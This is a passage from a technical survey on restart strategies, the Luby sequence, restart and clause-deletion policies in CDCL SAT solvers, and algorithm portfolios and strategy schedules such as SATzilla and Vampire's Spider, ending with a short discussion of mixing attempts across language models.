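Anyone using the Luby sequence has to choose the length of a unit. The theorem holds whether a unit is one backtrack, a second or an hour, because a poor choice only changes the constant factor. But that factor can be large. With a unit of 100 instead of 1, the expected total in the example rises from 17 to about 1,555, which is worse than never restarting.

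Wu and van Beek measured the effect on scheduling problems from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. They ran a randomised solver 1,000 times on each of 6,377 hard problems, with a limit of ten minutes per run. They used 927 of the problems to choose the unit and the growth factor of the sequence, and tested these on the other 5,450. For the version of the solver that did the least reasoning between guesses, the expected time to solve all the test problems was:

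| Restart method | Expected time |
|---|---|
| No restarts | 295 days |
| Luby sequence with default settings | 62 days |
| Luby sequence with tuned settings | 7.6 days |
| Best fixed cutoff for each problem | 4.6 days |

These totals are partly simulated. For each run that reached the ten-minute limit, they use a random draw from a power law with α = 0.5 in place of the run's time, an assumption that favours restarts.

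A second experiment didn't require that assumption, because it only counted the problems left unsolved after ten minutes. For the solver version that did the most reasoning, the default Luby sequence left an expected 187 problems unsolved, compared with 85 without restarts. Tuning the sequence's unit reduced this to 85 at best, the same as without restarts. The tuning doesn't have to be precise, since a unit wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred still worked reasonably well.

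When there is a deadline, the unit can be a percentage of the total time available, as in *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Traveling Salesperson and Minimum Vertex Cover* (2016).

### Schedules learned from many problems

The lower bound assumes no knowledge of F, but people often solve many similar problems and can learn from the earlier ones. However, a single fixed cutoff learned from pooled data can fail badly. In Wu and van Beek's ten-minute experiment, with the same version of the solver, such a cutoff left an expected 2,056 of the 5,450 problems unsolved because the easy problems had determined it and it was too short for the others. If no run on a problem can succeed within the cutoff, restarting at that cutoff will never solve it. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber avoid this by alternating their learned cutoff with the Luby sequence, whose runs eventually become long enough.

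Another approach is to learn a schedule of different cutoffs. Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007), in *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, showed how to compute a nearly optimal schedule when the run-time distribution of every problem in a set is known. They also gave bounds on how well a schedule learned from a sample will work on new problems, and presented algorithms that adjust the schedule as problems arrive.

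*New Techniques for Algorithm Portfolio Design* (2012) describes a related greedy method. At each step, it adds the run that is expected to solve the most additional problems per unit of time. Suppose a set contains 60 easy problems, on which a run has a 50% chance of succeeding after one minute, and 40 hard ones, on which it has a 50% chance after ten. A one-minute run solves 30 problems on average, while a ten-minute run solves 50, or 5 per minute. The method therefore starts with one-minute runs, and each solves half as many problems as the last on average. After four, a fifth would solve 1.9 problems per minute and a ten-minute run would solve 2.2, so the method switches to ten-minute runs. A greedy schedule is at most four times worse than the best possible one, and guaranteeing anything better than a factor of four is NP-hard.

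### Pausing and running in parallel

The Luby sequence throws away the work in every failed run. If the solver can pause, it can return to an old run instead. Ashur and Har-Peled propose advancing many runs at different speeds, with the second at half the speed of the first, the third at a third of it, and so on. They also propose a version of the Luby sequence that saves a limited number of its longest runs and resumes one when a longer cutoff comes up. Both methods stay within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. Pausing improves on restarting by at most a constant factor, because a restarting solver can imitate any pausing scheme by replacing each paused run with a new one of twice the length.

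For many processors, they suggest drawing each cutoff at random, choosing t units with probability proportional to 1/t². This strategy also comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum with high probability. Each processor can draw its own cutoffs without coordinating with the others.

*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) tested these methods on a program that plans robot movements by random sampling. One task was to steer a block through a narrow hole in a wall, and another was to get through a maze. The table gives average times in seconds on a desktop computer running 12 processes at once.

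| Method | Block through a hole | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 12 independent runs, no restarts | 117.5 | 124.8 |
| Luby sequence | 14.7 | 318.6 |
| Luby sequence with saved runs | 19.8 | 221.0 |
| Random cutoffs (1/t²) | 18.1 | 247.5 |
| Many runs at different speeds | 24.9 | 165.0 |

Planning the block's movement sometimes takes a second and sometimes more than 50 minutes, so restarts help a great deal. No run solves the maze within a few seconds, so short runs waste time there, and saving their work helps. On harder tasks, however, the method with many speeds accumulated so many paused processes that they probably slowed the computer down. Amato and colleagues recommend using N − 1 of N processors for restarts and the last for one uninterrupted run, in case the problem is like the maze.

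They also measured how much longer the search takes without knowing the distribution. In a test with 96 processes, where a robot arm had to reach into a cluttered shelf, the best of four fixed cutoffs took 48 seconds on average and the Luby sequence took 58. This slowdown is modest compared with the logarithmic factor in the worst-case bound.

### Problems with no solution

All these guarantees assume that a run has some chance of success. If a problem has no solution and the solver can't prove this, F(c) is zero for every c, so the formula for the expected total divides by zero and every restart sequence runs forever. A solver that can prove there is no solution does finish its runs if given enough time. The Luby sequence eventually allows that much time, though it may waste a lot of effort first, as it does when every run takes 1,000 units.

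A long series of failures rules out some possibilities, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a problem is impossible or merely very hard. After 524,288 units, a solver following the Luby sequence has made 65,535 runs. If each run had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding in its first unit, the probability of no success by then would be only 0.14%. With one chance in a million, it would be 94%, and for an impossible problem it is 100%.

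The theorem also assumes that the solver will continue until it succeeds, whatever the cost, so it provides no abandonment rule.

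## Restarts in SAT solvers that keep what they learn

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman analysed restarts that erase all earlier work. The SAT solvers that now win competitions use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the mid-1990s in which the solver turns each contradiction into a new constraint. They restart far more often than the algorithms in that analysis, and they keep most of these constraints when they restart.

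### Learning from a conflict

A CDCL solver works on a list of clauses, each of which joins simple conditions with "or". Every clause must hold. Take these four, over six variables:

1. not c, or d
2. not a, or not d, or e
3. not d, or not e
4. b, or f

The solver starts with a guess, called a decision, that a is true. This forces no other values, so the solver makes two more decisions, setting b and c to true. Clause 1 can now hold only if d is true, and clause 2 then requires e to be true. But clause 3 fails if d and e are both true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

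An older backtracking solver would undo c and try the opposite value. A CDCL solver first traces the conflict to its causes. Clause 3 failed because d and e were both true, and a and d together had forced e to be true. So a and d can never both be true, and the solver adds a fifth clause, "not a, or not d". This clause follows from the others, so it removes no solutions. Tracing d back to c would have given "not a, or not c", which is a weaker constraint because d can be true without c.

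The solver then jumps back to just after it set a, the earliest point at which the new clause forces a value. It erases the values of b, c, d and e, sets d to false because of the new clause, and sets c to false because of clause 1. Setting b to true again completes a solution, whatever the values of e and f. If a conflict occurs with no decisions in place, the formula has no solution.

The jump erased b, although b had nothing to do with the conflict. *The Effect of Restarts on the Efficiency of Clause Learning* (Huang, 2007) pointed out that such jumps can skip branches the solver has never explored. The paper therefore regarded a CDCL solver as a program that builds a proof one learned clause at a time, rather than one that searches a tree of possibilities. On this view, a restart is just a longer jump back.

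### What a restart keeps

In the example, a restart would also erase the value assigned to a. But the solver would keep the learned clause, so the next time it set a to true, it would immediately set d and c to false.

The solver also keeps a score for each variable and the last value it assigned to it. A variable's score rises when the variable takes part in a conflict and decays over time. For its next decision, the solver picks the unset variable with the highest score and normally gives it its saved value. After a restart, it therefore tends to rebuild much of the old assignment, but assigns the variables from recent conflicts earlier. Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024), in *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, call this a warm restart and note that solvers may perform hundreds of them per second.

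According to Huang, restarts help because the solver made its early decisions before it learned most of what its scores now reflect. A restart lets it make those decisions again with the new scores. Li, Fleming and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* that restarts are useless for solvers with a fixed variable order and fixed preferred values. After a restart, such a solver repeats its earlier decisions until it is back where an ordinary jump would have left it.

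### Fixed schedules

Early CDCL solvers restarted after a set number of conflicts. Huang compared several of these restart schedules on 251 industrial problems, with a limit of two hours each. All the schedules ran in TiniSat, a small solver that used no randomness and never deleted a clause. The middle column shows how many restarts each schedule makes in a million conflicts.

| Schedule | Restarts per million conflicts | Problems solved |
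|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 0 | 127 |
| MiniSat 1.14: after 100 conflicts, then 1.5 times longer each time | 21 | 164 |
| zChaff: every 700 conflicts | 1,428 | 166 |
| BerkMin: every 550 conflicts | 1,818 | 168 |
| After 32 conflicts, then 1.1 times longer each time | 84 | 174 |
| Siege: every 16,000 conflicts | 62 | 178 |
| Luby sequence with a unit of 32 conflicts | about 5,500 | 180 |

Every restart schedule solved at least 37 more problems than the solver without restarts. The ranking among the schedules is much less reliable than the benefit of restarting. Siege's 62 restarts worked almost as well as the Luby sequence's 5,500. In Huang's online results, the Luby sequence solved 182 problems with a unit of 512 conflicts but only 175 with a unit of 128, so the choice of unit mattered more than the choice between the Luby sequence and Siege's fixed interval.

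The choice of schedule mattered more on individual families of problems. On ten satisfiable problems from processor verification, TiniSat needed 10,547 seconds without restarts and 1,489 with the Luby sequence. Yet one of the ten took 58 seconds without restarts and 77 with them. Huang concluded that adapting restarts to the problem could work much better than any fixed schedule.

MiniSat adopted the Luby sequence in version 2.0. PicoSAT, by Armin Biere, combined two geometric schedules. The interval between restarts grew by 10% after each restart until it reached a limit, then went back to its shortest length, and the limit grew by 10%. PicoSAT also postponed restarts when many variables were changing values.

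### Restarting when the clauses get worse

The solver Glucose, by Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon, instead measures the quality of the clauses it learns by their literal block distance, or LBD. It groups the variables in a learned clause by the decision that was most recent when each got its value, then counts the groups. In "not a, or not d", a belongs to the first decision and d to the third, so the LBD is 2. Clauses with a low LBD tend to be more useful. Zhang and colleagues counted how often clauses helped to produce later ones. Clauses with an LBD of 3 had 26% as many uses as those with an LBD of 2, and clauses with an LBD of 7 had 7% as many.

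Glucose restarts when recent clauses are clearly worse than usual. If tᵢ is the LBD of the clause from the i-th conflict, it restarts after conflict n when

(tₙ + tₙ₋₁ + … + tₙ₋₄₉)/50 > 1.25 · (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)/n,

provided that at least 50 conflicts have passed since the last restart. With an overall average of 8, for example, it restarts once the average of the last 50 clauses exceeds 10.

Biere and Fröhlich (2015), in *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes*, replaced both averages with exponential moving averages, which give recent clauses more weight and need no stored list. After each conflict, their solver updates a fast average f and a slow average s:

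f ← f + (t − f)/32

s ← s + (t − s)/16,384

This rule restarts the solver when f > 1.15·s, again with a minimum of 50 conflicts between restarts. The rule and many fixed schedules were tested in the solver Lingeling on 300 problems from the 2014 SAT Competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

| Restart rule | Satisfiable problems solved | Unsatisfiable problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
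| Every 2 conflicts | 40 | 82 | 122 |
| Every 8 conflicts | 49 | 90 | 139 |
| Every 64 conflicts | 73 | 88 | 161 |
| Every 256 conflicts | 83 | 85 | 168 |
| Every 512 conflicts | 79 | 79 | 158 |
| Luby sequence, unit of 2 conflicts | 80 | 88 | 168 |
| PicoSAT's nested schedule, shortest interval of 1 conflict | 80 | 81 | 161 |
| Moving averages of LBD | 86 | 95 | 181 |

The adaptive rule did best on both kinds of problem. Choosing the best fixed interval for each family in hindsight would have solved 180 problems, and the adaptive rule matched that without using information about the family. Biere and Fröhlich chose the slow average's rate of change by testing several values on these same 300 problems, which slightly inflates the result, but four neighbouring settings all solved at least 177.

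The average interval between restarts doesn't predict performance well. The Luby sequence in the table restarts every 17 conflicts on average and solved 168 problems, whereas restarting at a fixed interval of 16 conflicts solved only 144. The Luby sequence does well because it mixes many short runs with a few very long ones.

### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

The table also shows that longer intervals between restarts work better on satisfiable problems. With restarts every 8 conflicts instead of every 256, Lingeling solved five more unsatisfiable problems but 34 fewer satisfiable ones. To find a solution, the solver has to extend one assignment until it covers every variable, and a restart can interrupt it just before it finishes. An unsatisfiable formula has no solution, so only the learned clauses bring the solver closer to an answer.

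Audemard and Simon found the same difference in Glucose and added a rule to protect promising assignments. From version 2.1, Glucose cancels a restart if the number of assigned variables is well above its average over the last 5,000 conflicts. Lingeling's version of the rule requires the number to be more than 1.4 times the average.

The difference is only a tendency. In one family of hardware problems, Lingeling solved 13 unsatisfiable problems when it restarted every 64 conflicts, but 9 when it restarted every 2 and 6 when it restarted every 512. In another, it solved the most unsatisfiable problems when it restarted every 8 conflicts.

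Because it isn't known in advance whether a formula is satisfiable, many solvers now alternate between frequent and rare restarts. *Between SAT and UNSAT* traced the difference between solving satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas to the effects of restarts, variable scores and learned clauses. It reported that mixing two restart strategies in one solver, COMiniSatPS, improved results on both kinds of formula. Biere's later solvers CaDiCaL and Kissat switch between a "focused" mode, which restarts often based on moving averages of LBD, and a "stable" mode, which restarts rarely on a Luby schedule. If one mode suits the formula and gets half the effort, the solver wastes at most about half its time, and clauses it learns in the other mode may still help.

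### Why restarts still help

Gomes and colleagues explained restarts as an escape from rare but extremely long runs. Li and colleagues reject that explanation for CDCL solvers, mainly because these solvers carry clauses and scores from one run into the next, while the proof that restarts remove a heavy tail requires independent runs. They also point out that restarts help solvers that use no randomness, such as TiniSat. This argument is weaker, because a deterministic solver can also make an unlucky early choice, and its new scores can lead it to choose differently after a restart.

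The rival explanation is that restarts produce better clauses. During a long run, the solver builds up a stack of old decisions, and its conflicts involve variables from many of them. After a restart, the solver branches first on variables from recent conflicts, so it tends to reach the next conflict after fewer decisions. Measurements in *Machine Learning for SAT Solvers* support this account, since restarts shortened the stack and lowered the LBD of new clauses. This account also explains why very frequent restarts help on many unsatisfiable formulas.

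Luck still strongly affects running time on satisfiable problems. Zhang and colleagues took 272 problems that Kissat-MAB, a winner of the 2021 SAT Competition, could solve within 5,000 seconds. They ran it on each problem 100 times with different random initial variable orders. For a third of the satisfiable problems, at least one order made the solver 32 or more times faster. The standard deviation of the running time averaged 72% of the mean on satisfiable problems and 27% on unsatisfiable ones. The solver was restarting constantly throughout, so warm restarts evidently don't remove the effect of a bad initial order.

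Theory supports both explanations, for different formulas. Li and colleagues constructed satisfiable formulas with a few control variables that must all be true. Their model solver chooses variables as well as possible but picks each value at random. With ten control variables, it can set those first and restart whenever one comes up false, which takes 1,024 tries on average. Once all ten are true, the rest is easy to solve. Without restarts, the solver almost always makes a wrong choice within its first few decisions and then needs exponential time to prove it wrong. The proof that the solver is fast with restarts doesn't use learned clauses, so the whole benefit here comes from escaping bad choices.

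Their other main result concerns unsatisfiable formulas in which early conflicts raise the scores of variables in a hard part of the formula. The solver then spends exponential time there. Restarts reduce this to polynomial time if the solver keeps its learned clauses but erases its scores. Its first decisions after each restart are then random, and they sometimes fall on a small strong backdoor. Each time they do, the solver learns a clause containing only backdoor variables, and eventually these clauses complete the proof. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary solvers, because they keep their scores.

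The value of restarts is less clear for ideal solvers, which always make the best possible decisions. With unlimited restarts, such a solver can come within a polynomial factor of the shortest proof in resolution, the standard proof system for clauses. Beame and Sabharwal object that results of this kind rely on unusual learning methods, on many restarts for a single proof step, or on models that differ in key ways from real solvers. As of 2020, according to Li and colleagues, nobody knew whether an ideal solver could do equally well without restarts.

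### What to forget

Solvers can't keep every clause they learn. Each time a solver sets a variable, it has to check which clauses now force a value, and millions of extra clauses make this very slow. Lecture notes from Freiburg's Chair of Computer Architecture describe the usual compromise, which is to keep all clauses with an LBD of 2 or less permanently and delete half of the others at each clean-up.

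Deleting clauses may have benefits beyond speed. In *Too much information*, Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) ran Glucose on 53 hard formulas and saved every clause it learned. They then ran it on 5,000 extended versions of each formula, each made by permanently adding a random 1% of the saved clauses. The average running time fell for 31 formulas and rose for 21. Glucose had solved all the original formulas within 95 minutes, but it needed more than ten days for some of the extended versions.

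For 13 formulas, the solver took longer even though it met fewer conflicts on average, probably because it had more clauses to check. For six others, the number of conflicts rose too, so slower checking can't be the whole explanation. Krüger and colleagues conclude that some clauses misdirect the search. However, they compared the average of 5,000 runs with a single run on the original formula. If that run was lucky, the added clauses would look harmful even if they weren't. Luck matters most on satisfiable formulas, where the solver also slowed down more often (12 of 19, compared with 9 of 34 unsatisfiable ones).

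They also found that some of the running-time distributions were long-tailed, and inferred that solvers should occasionally discard their learned clauses along with the current assignment. Zhang and colleagues tested such "cold" restarts directly, a choice that language-model agents also face when they start again from a summary of earlier work. They kept the frequent warm restarts and added a few cold ones, typically three per problem, that also erased one kind of stored information. These are the results for Kissat-MAB on two sets of 400 competition problems:

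| Erased at a cold restart | 2020: satisfiable | 2020: unsatisfiable | 2021: satisfiable | 2021: unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 151 | 121 | 142 | 147 |
| Variable order | 159 | 122 | 143 | 152 |
| Saved values | 156 | 122 | 142 | 150 |
| All learned clauses | 158 | 109 | 143 | 137 |

The gains are hard to trust because Zhang and colleagues ran each version once per problem, tried ten intervals between cold restarts and reported the best. Luck matters so much on these problems that the best of ten versions would probably beat the original even if forgetting had no effect. The losses are more convincing because they appeared despite this advantage. Solvers that deleted all their learned clauses solved between 6 and 12 fewer unsatisfiable problems in every test, across three solvers and both sets of problems. Keeping only the clauses with an LBD of 3 or less avoided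 almost all of the loss in Kissat-MAB. Making every restart cold was much worse than adding a few cold restarts.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 32 copies of Kissat-MAB in parallel on the 2020 problems. Each copy reset its variable order at random from time to time, and the copies did not share clauses. Together they solved 182 satisfiable problems, up from 151 for the original solver on one processor, but only 125 unsatisfiable ones, up from 121.

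## Vampire and SATzilla: dividing time among strategies

The 32 copies of Kissat-MAB differed only in their random choices, so a kind of formula that one copy can't solve will usually be too hard for the others. A different solver might succeed, but running it leaves less time for the first. *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) treats this as an investment problem. A portfolio of algorithms divides its time among methods that are unlikely to get stuck together, much as an investor holds shares that are unlikely to fall together.

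### Two methods on one computer

Suppose methods A and B each solve 90% of a set of problems in one hour per problem and need 100 hours for each of the others. A computer runs both at half speed and stops when either finishes. This takes 2 hours if at least one method is fast on the problem, and 200 hours if both are slow.

| Arrangement | Problems slow for both | Average time (hours) | Standard deviation (hours) |
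|---|---|---|---|
| One method alone | – | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| Both, slow on different problems | 0% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both, slow independently of each other | 1% | 4.0 | 19.7 |
| Both, slow on the same problems | 10% | 21.8 | 59.4 |

If the two methods fail independently, splitting the computer's time between them gives a lower average time and a smaller spread than running either alone. If they always fail on the same problems, adding the second method only doubles the time each problem takes. Splitting the time improves the average only if B is slow on fewer than 45% of the problems that are slow for A, and it improves the standard deviation as well only if that figure is below 23%.

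The shares don't have to be equal. If the methods need times T₁ and T₂ when running alone, and get fractions f₁ and f₂ of the computer, the portfolio takes

T = min(T₁/f₁, T₂/f₂).

Huberman and Lukose's patent, *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, applies this to two copies of a randomised search. The task was to colour a graph of 100 points with three colours so that no two linked points matched. The standard deviation of the run time was lowest when one copy got 1.3% of the time, and the average was lowest when it got 6%. Performance rose by about 30%. Such a small share is enough because short runs often succeed, so the copy with less time can finish while the other is stuck. On 20 other graphs, where the inventors had not measured the run-time distribution, the 1.3% share still improved speed by 22% on average.

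Taking turns can work better than running side by side. In the invented example, if the computer runs A for an hour, then B for an hour, and then resumes A until it finishes, the average falls to 2.1 hours, even with independent failures. But this requires knowing that an hour is the right length for a turn.

### When copies of one method do better

Adding a second method doesn't help if the first is at least as likely to have finished at any given time. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, first presented in 1997, Gomes and Selman (2013) found that one search rule often dominated the others in this way on Latin squares. They suggested this might explain why researchers on hard search problems had paid little attention to combining algorithms.

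On sparse grids of order 20, one of the two best rules was quick but erratic, and was more likely to finish within the first few backtracks. The other was slower but steadier, and was more likely to finish within any larger number. The best combination depended on how many processors were available. With two processors, both should run the steadier rule. With five, a mixture had a lower average time and a slightly higher standard deviation. With 20, every processor should run the erratic rule, since at least one of the 20 runs would probably be short.

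A report by Gomes (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research*, describes a more extreme case from later work with Selman. They compared two ways of solving a logistics problem, a cautious search, which always expands the most promising partial plan, and a depth-first search, which commits to one plan and follows it to the end. On two processors, two cautious searches examined about 700 partial plans on average, while two depth-first searches examined 4,397. On 20 processors, running 20 depth-first searches worked best, so a method that performs badly alone can be the best one to run many times.

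In both experiments, the researchers ran the methods thousands of times on a single problem, so all the variation came from luck. Running more copies of a method or restarting it can compensate for bad luck, but solving a problem that the method is bad at requires a different method.

### SATzilla: predicting the best solver

SAT solvers differ greatly in which formulas they are good at. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) ran seven solvers on 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, with a limit of 20 minutes each. About 68% of the formulas were solved by at least one solver. The table shows how many of those each of four solvers solved.

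| Solver | Random formulas | Handmade formulas | Industrial formulas | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% | 73% |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% | 57% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% | 50% |

March_dl04 has the best overall record, but Eureka solves twice as many industrial formulas as it does. SATzilla chooses a solver for each formula instead of always running March_dl04.

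SATzilla first runs two *pre-solvers* for a few seconds each. In the version for all kinds of formulas, March_dl04 runs for 5 seconds and solves 43% of them. Then SAPS, a local-search solver, runs for 2 seconds and solves 14.5% of the rest. Xu and colleagues chose SAPS because its running times had almost no correlation with March_dl04's on the remaining formulas that both could solve (r = 0.118).

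If the formula is still unsolved, SATzilla calculates 48 features of it within a minute. Some are simple, such as the number of clauses per variable, and others come from short trial runs, such as how far a local search gets in one second. SATzilla uses these features to predict how long each solver would take, then runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next best. If SATzilla can't calculate the features, it runs a backup solver chosen in advance.

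Each prediction is a weighted sum of features and products of features, fitted to the logarithm of the solver's past running times. Many of those times are censored at the 1,200-second limit. Discarding the censored runs, or treating them as if they had finished at the limit, would make the solver look too fast. Xu and colleagues use a method from survival statistics. They first fit the model as if every censored run had finished at 1,200 seconds. They then replace each of those times with the model's estimate of how long the run would have taken, given that it took more than 1,200 seconds, and fit the model again. They repeat these last two steps until the estimates stop changing. For example, if the model predicts 1,200 seconds for a censored run and its errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the new estimate is about 7,500 seconds. In an earlier comparison by the same group,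 this method was significantly more accurate than either discarding the censored runs or treating them as finished.

Adding a solver can make SATzilla worse, because its predictions are imperfect and each extra solver adds another chance to choose badly. Xu and colleagues therefore tried every subset of the seven solvers. The best subset for random formulas contained three, and the best for all formulas contained five.

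More than 30 solvers entered the 2007 SAT Competition, and SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. It won no medal for satisfiable random formulas, where local-search solvers took the top places. SATzilla's main set contained no local-search solvers at the time, and a selector can't do better on any given formula than the best solver available to it. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) reported that SATzilla regularly won categories of the competition but was hard to understand or modify. It proposed a simpler selector that looks up which solvers did well on the most similar past formulas.

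### How Spider builds Vampire's schedules

Theorem provers got a similar benefit from a single program with many settings. In 1997 a prover called Gandalf won a division of CASC, the annual competition for theorem provers, by running several strategies one after another. A strategy assigns a value to every option. Vampire has more than 200 options, so there would be about 10⁶⁰ strategies even if each option had only two values. A *strategy schedule* lists some of these strategies, each with a time limit. In *The Vampire Diary*, Bártek and colleagues advise users to run a schedule because a single strategy is unlikely to suit their problem.

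Andrei Voronkov, one of Vampire's creators, has used a tool called Spider to build Vampire's schedules since 2010, but he didn't explain how it works until 2023. Spider picks a problem that no known strategy solves and tries random strategies on it. When one succeeds, Spider changes its options one at a time to make it as fast as possible on that problem, and returns options to their default values where this doesn't slow it down. It then tests the improved strategy on all the other problems and records the times.

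In *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (2024), Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda repeated the process on 7,866 problems from TPTP, the standard library of problems for theorem provers. They took the time limits for the random trials from the Luby sequence, starting with a unit of about a second. After 20 days on 120 processor cores, they had 1,096 strategies, which together solved 6,796 of the problems. Vampire's default strategy solved 4,264 in about two minutes each. Many of the new strategies were very weak on the library as a whole, but each had solved a problem that was unsolved at the time.

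To build a schedule, they used the same greedy rule as for restart schedules, which always adds whatever solves the most additional problems per unit of extra time. Here, each step either introduces a new strategy or extends the time limit of one already in the schedule. For example, suppose that three strategies have these results on seven problems:

| Strategy | Problems solved, with time needed |
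|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 2 seconds; 5 in 5 seconds |
| B | 1, 2 and 3 in 2 seconds; 4 in 3 seconds |
| C | 6 and 7 in 4 seconds |

The program first gives A 2 seconds, during which A solves two problems per second. B would now solve no new problems. Extending A to 5 seconds would solve one more problem in 3 extra seconds, while C would solve two more in 4 seconds, so the program schedules C next. It extends A last, and the final schedule solves all seven problems in 9 seconds. The schedule omits B, although B solves twice as many problems as C.

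With a limit of about two minutes per problem, an exact method took more than 16 hours to find the best possible schedule. The greedy method took less than a minute, and its schedule solved more than 99% as many problems as the best one.

*A Higher-Order Vampire* (Bhayat and Suda, 2024) used the same approach for higher-order logic, in which statements can also range over functions and properties. Bhayat and Suda collected 1,158 strategies in about two weeks and used 278 of them in their schedule. The table compares this schedule with one of the best single strategies on 3,914 problems.

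| Time limit per problem | Single strategy | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,811 | 2,067 |
| 10 seconds | 1,949 | 2,436 |
| 30 seconds | 2,041 | 2,584 |
| 60 seconds | 2,094 | 2,642 |
| 120 seconds | not measured | 2,691 |
| 960 seconds | not measured | 2,775 |

The schedule solves more problems in one second than the single strategy does in 30. Giving the single strategy 60 times as long adds 283 problems, while switching to the schedule at the 60-second limit adds 548. Some of the useful settings make Vampire weaker in theory. One replaces the method for matching higher-order expressions with a simpler, first-order one. 56 of the problems have been solved only with this setting.

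### How much a schedule memorises

Bhayat and Suda tested their schedule on the same problems they used to build it, so the table exaggerates how well it would do on new ones. They also tried 5,000 problems from another source, of which the new Vampire solved 2,425 and the previous version solved 2,179. But Vampire's reasoning rules had also changed, and the two tests ran on different computers, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the schedule.

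Bártek and colleagues measured how much worse a schedule performs on problems it was not built from. They repeatedly split their 7,866 problems at random, built a schedule from 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They excluded every strategy that Spider had found by working on one of the test problems. With a limit of about 32 seconds, the greedy schedule solved the equivalent of 5,986 of the full 7,866 problems when run on those it was built from, and 5,616 when run on new ones.

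The difference of 370 problems is overfitting. Near the end of its construction, the schedule includes strategies that each solve one or two expensive problems and little else. These rarely help on new problems, and the time would be better spent on the strong strategies at the start. The researchers tried several ways to shift it, a kind of correction known as regularisation:

| Method | Problems it was built from | New problems |
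|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy schedule | 5,986 | 5,616 |
| Add a little time to every limit | 5,971 | 5,621 |
| Make every limit 10% longer | 5,946 | 5,626 |
| Give some credit for solving a problem again | 5,955 | 5,641 |
| Give more weight to the number of problems than to time | 5,905 | 5,704 |

The last method replaces the number of newly solved problems, n, with n^1.7 in the greedy rule, which favours longer runs that solve many problems at once. It gains 88 problems but loses 81. Bártek and colleagues chose the exponent by comparing results on these same test problems, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

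Searching harder for the best schedule helps much less. At the two-minute limit, the exact method's schedule solved 45 more problems than the greedy method's among those used to build the schedules, but only 8.5 more among new problems.

Overfitting loses far fewer problems than scheduling gains. Even the plain schedule solves 1,352 more new problems in 32 seconds than the default strategy does in two minutes. But the new problems come from the same library as the old ones and often resemble them, so a schedule may lose more to overfitting on a different kind of mathematics.

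### Chaotic provers and lucky measurements

The order of the axioms can determine whether Vampire finds a proof in time, even though it doesn't affect what follows from them. Vampire keeps a queue of formulas and repeatedly picks one to combine with those it has already used, favouring short formulas and old ones. Reordering the axioms can change which of two equally good candidates it picks first. The chosen formula produces new formulas, which join the queue and affect the next choice, so after thousands of steps the searches from the two orderings may have little in common.

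A strategy's recorded time on a problem depends partly on chance. When Bhayat and Suda built their schedule, they deliberately shuffled the input and randomised the prover, and treated each strategy as a Las Vegas algorithm that might succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Small measurement errors matter when a program picks the best of many measurements. Bártek and colleagues built a schedule of 553 strategies that should have solved 6,789 problems, but Vampire solved 6,612 when they ran it. Of the 178 expected problems that Vampire failed to solve, 121 had time limits only a few thousandths of a second longer than the recorded solving time. The greedy method had chosen times that were short by chance, and most of these problems usually took longer. The researchers recommend measuring the chosen strategies again before a competition.

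Luck can also make two strategies look complementary when they are identical. Suppose each has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems. One run of each strategy will solve about 50 problems, and the two runs together will solve about 75. Two runs of either strategy would also solve about 75. A fair test therefore compares a mixture with the same number of runs of its best member.

### Portfolios of language models

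The same comparison applies to a laboratory that can send a problem to two language models. Suppose that attempts cost the same and are independent, and that on a given problem model A fails with probability a and model B with probability b. Two attempts by A both fail with probability a², two by B with probability b², and one by each with probability ab. The mixed pair's advantage over the average of the other two is

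(a² + b²)/2 − ab = (a − b)²/2.

The advantage is zero on any problem where the models have the same chance of failing, and it grows as the difference between their chances grows. If A is better on every problem, two attempts by A are still the best choice.

Average scores can't reveal whether the models differ in this way. Suppose that each model has a 50% chance on 40 of 100 problems and no chance on the other 60. Both then score 20% with a single attempt, however much the two sets of 40 overlap. But the overlap determines how many problems the laboratory can expect to solve:

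| Problems within reach of both models | Two attempts by one model | One attempt by each | Ten attempts by one model | Five attempts by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 59 |
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 78 |

After ten attempts, one model has solved nearly all the problems it can solve, so further attempts add almost nothing. A second model then helps only if it can solve problems the first can't.

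Models from different companies may still fail on the same problems, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar training methods. To check whether they do, the laboratory needs an attempt log that records several attempts by each model on each problem. With only one attempt each, it couldn't tell luck from a real difference, as with the two identical strategies. The laboratory should also test its chosen mixture on new problems, since a mixture can overfit just as a schedule can.

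Any set of models will fail together on some problems, such as those whose formal statement is false or badly posed. When a verifier checks the answers, two models that make the same mistake only waste the second attempt. Shared mistakes do more harm when there is no verifier, because a reader may take the models' agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

Different strategies can fail on different problems even when they use the same model. All of Vampire's strategies run in the same program, and some of the most useful ones do poorly on most problems. A laboratory could similarly give one model different proof plans, tools or instructions, and keep those that solve problems the others miss.

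## Boolean Pythagorean triples: proving that no solution exists

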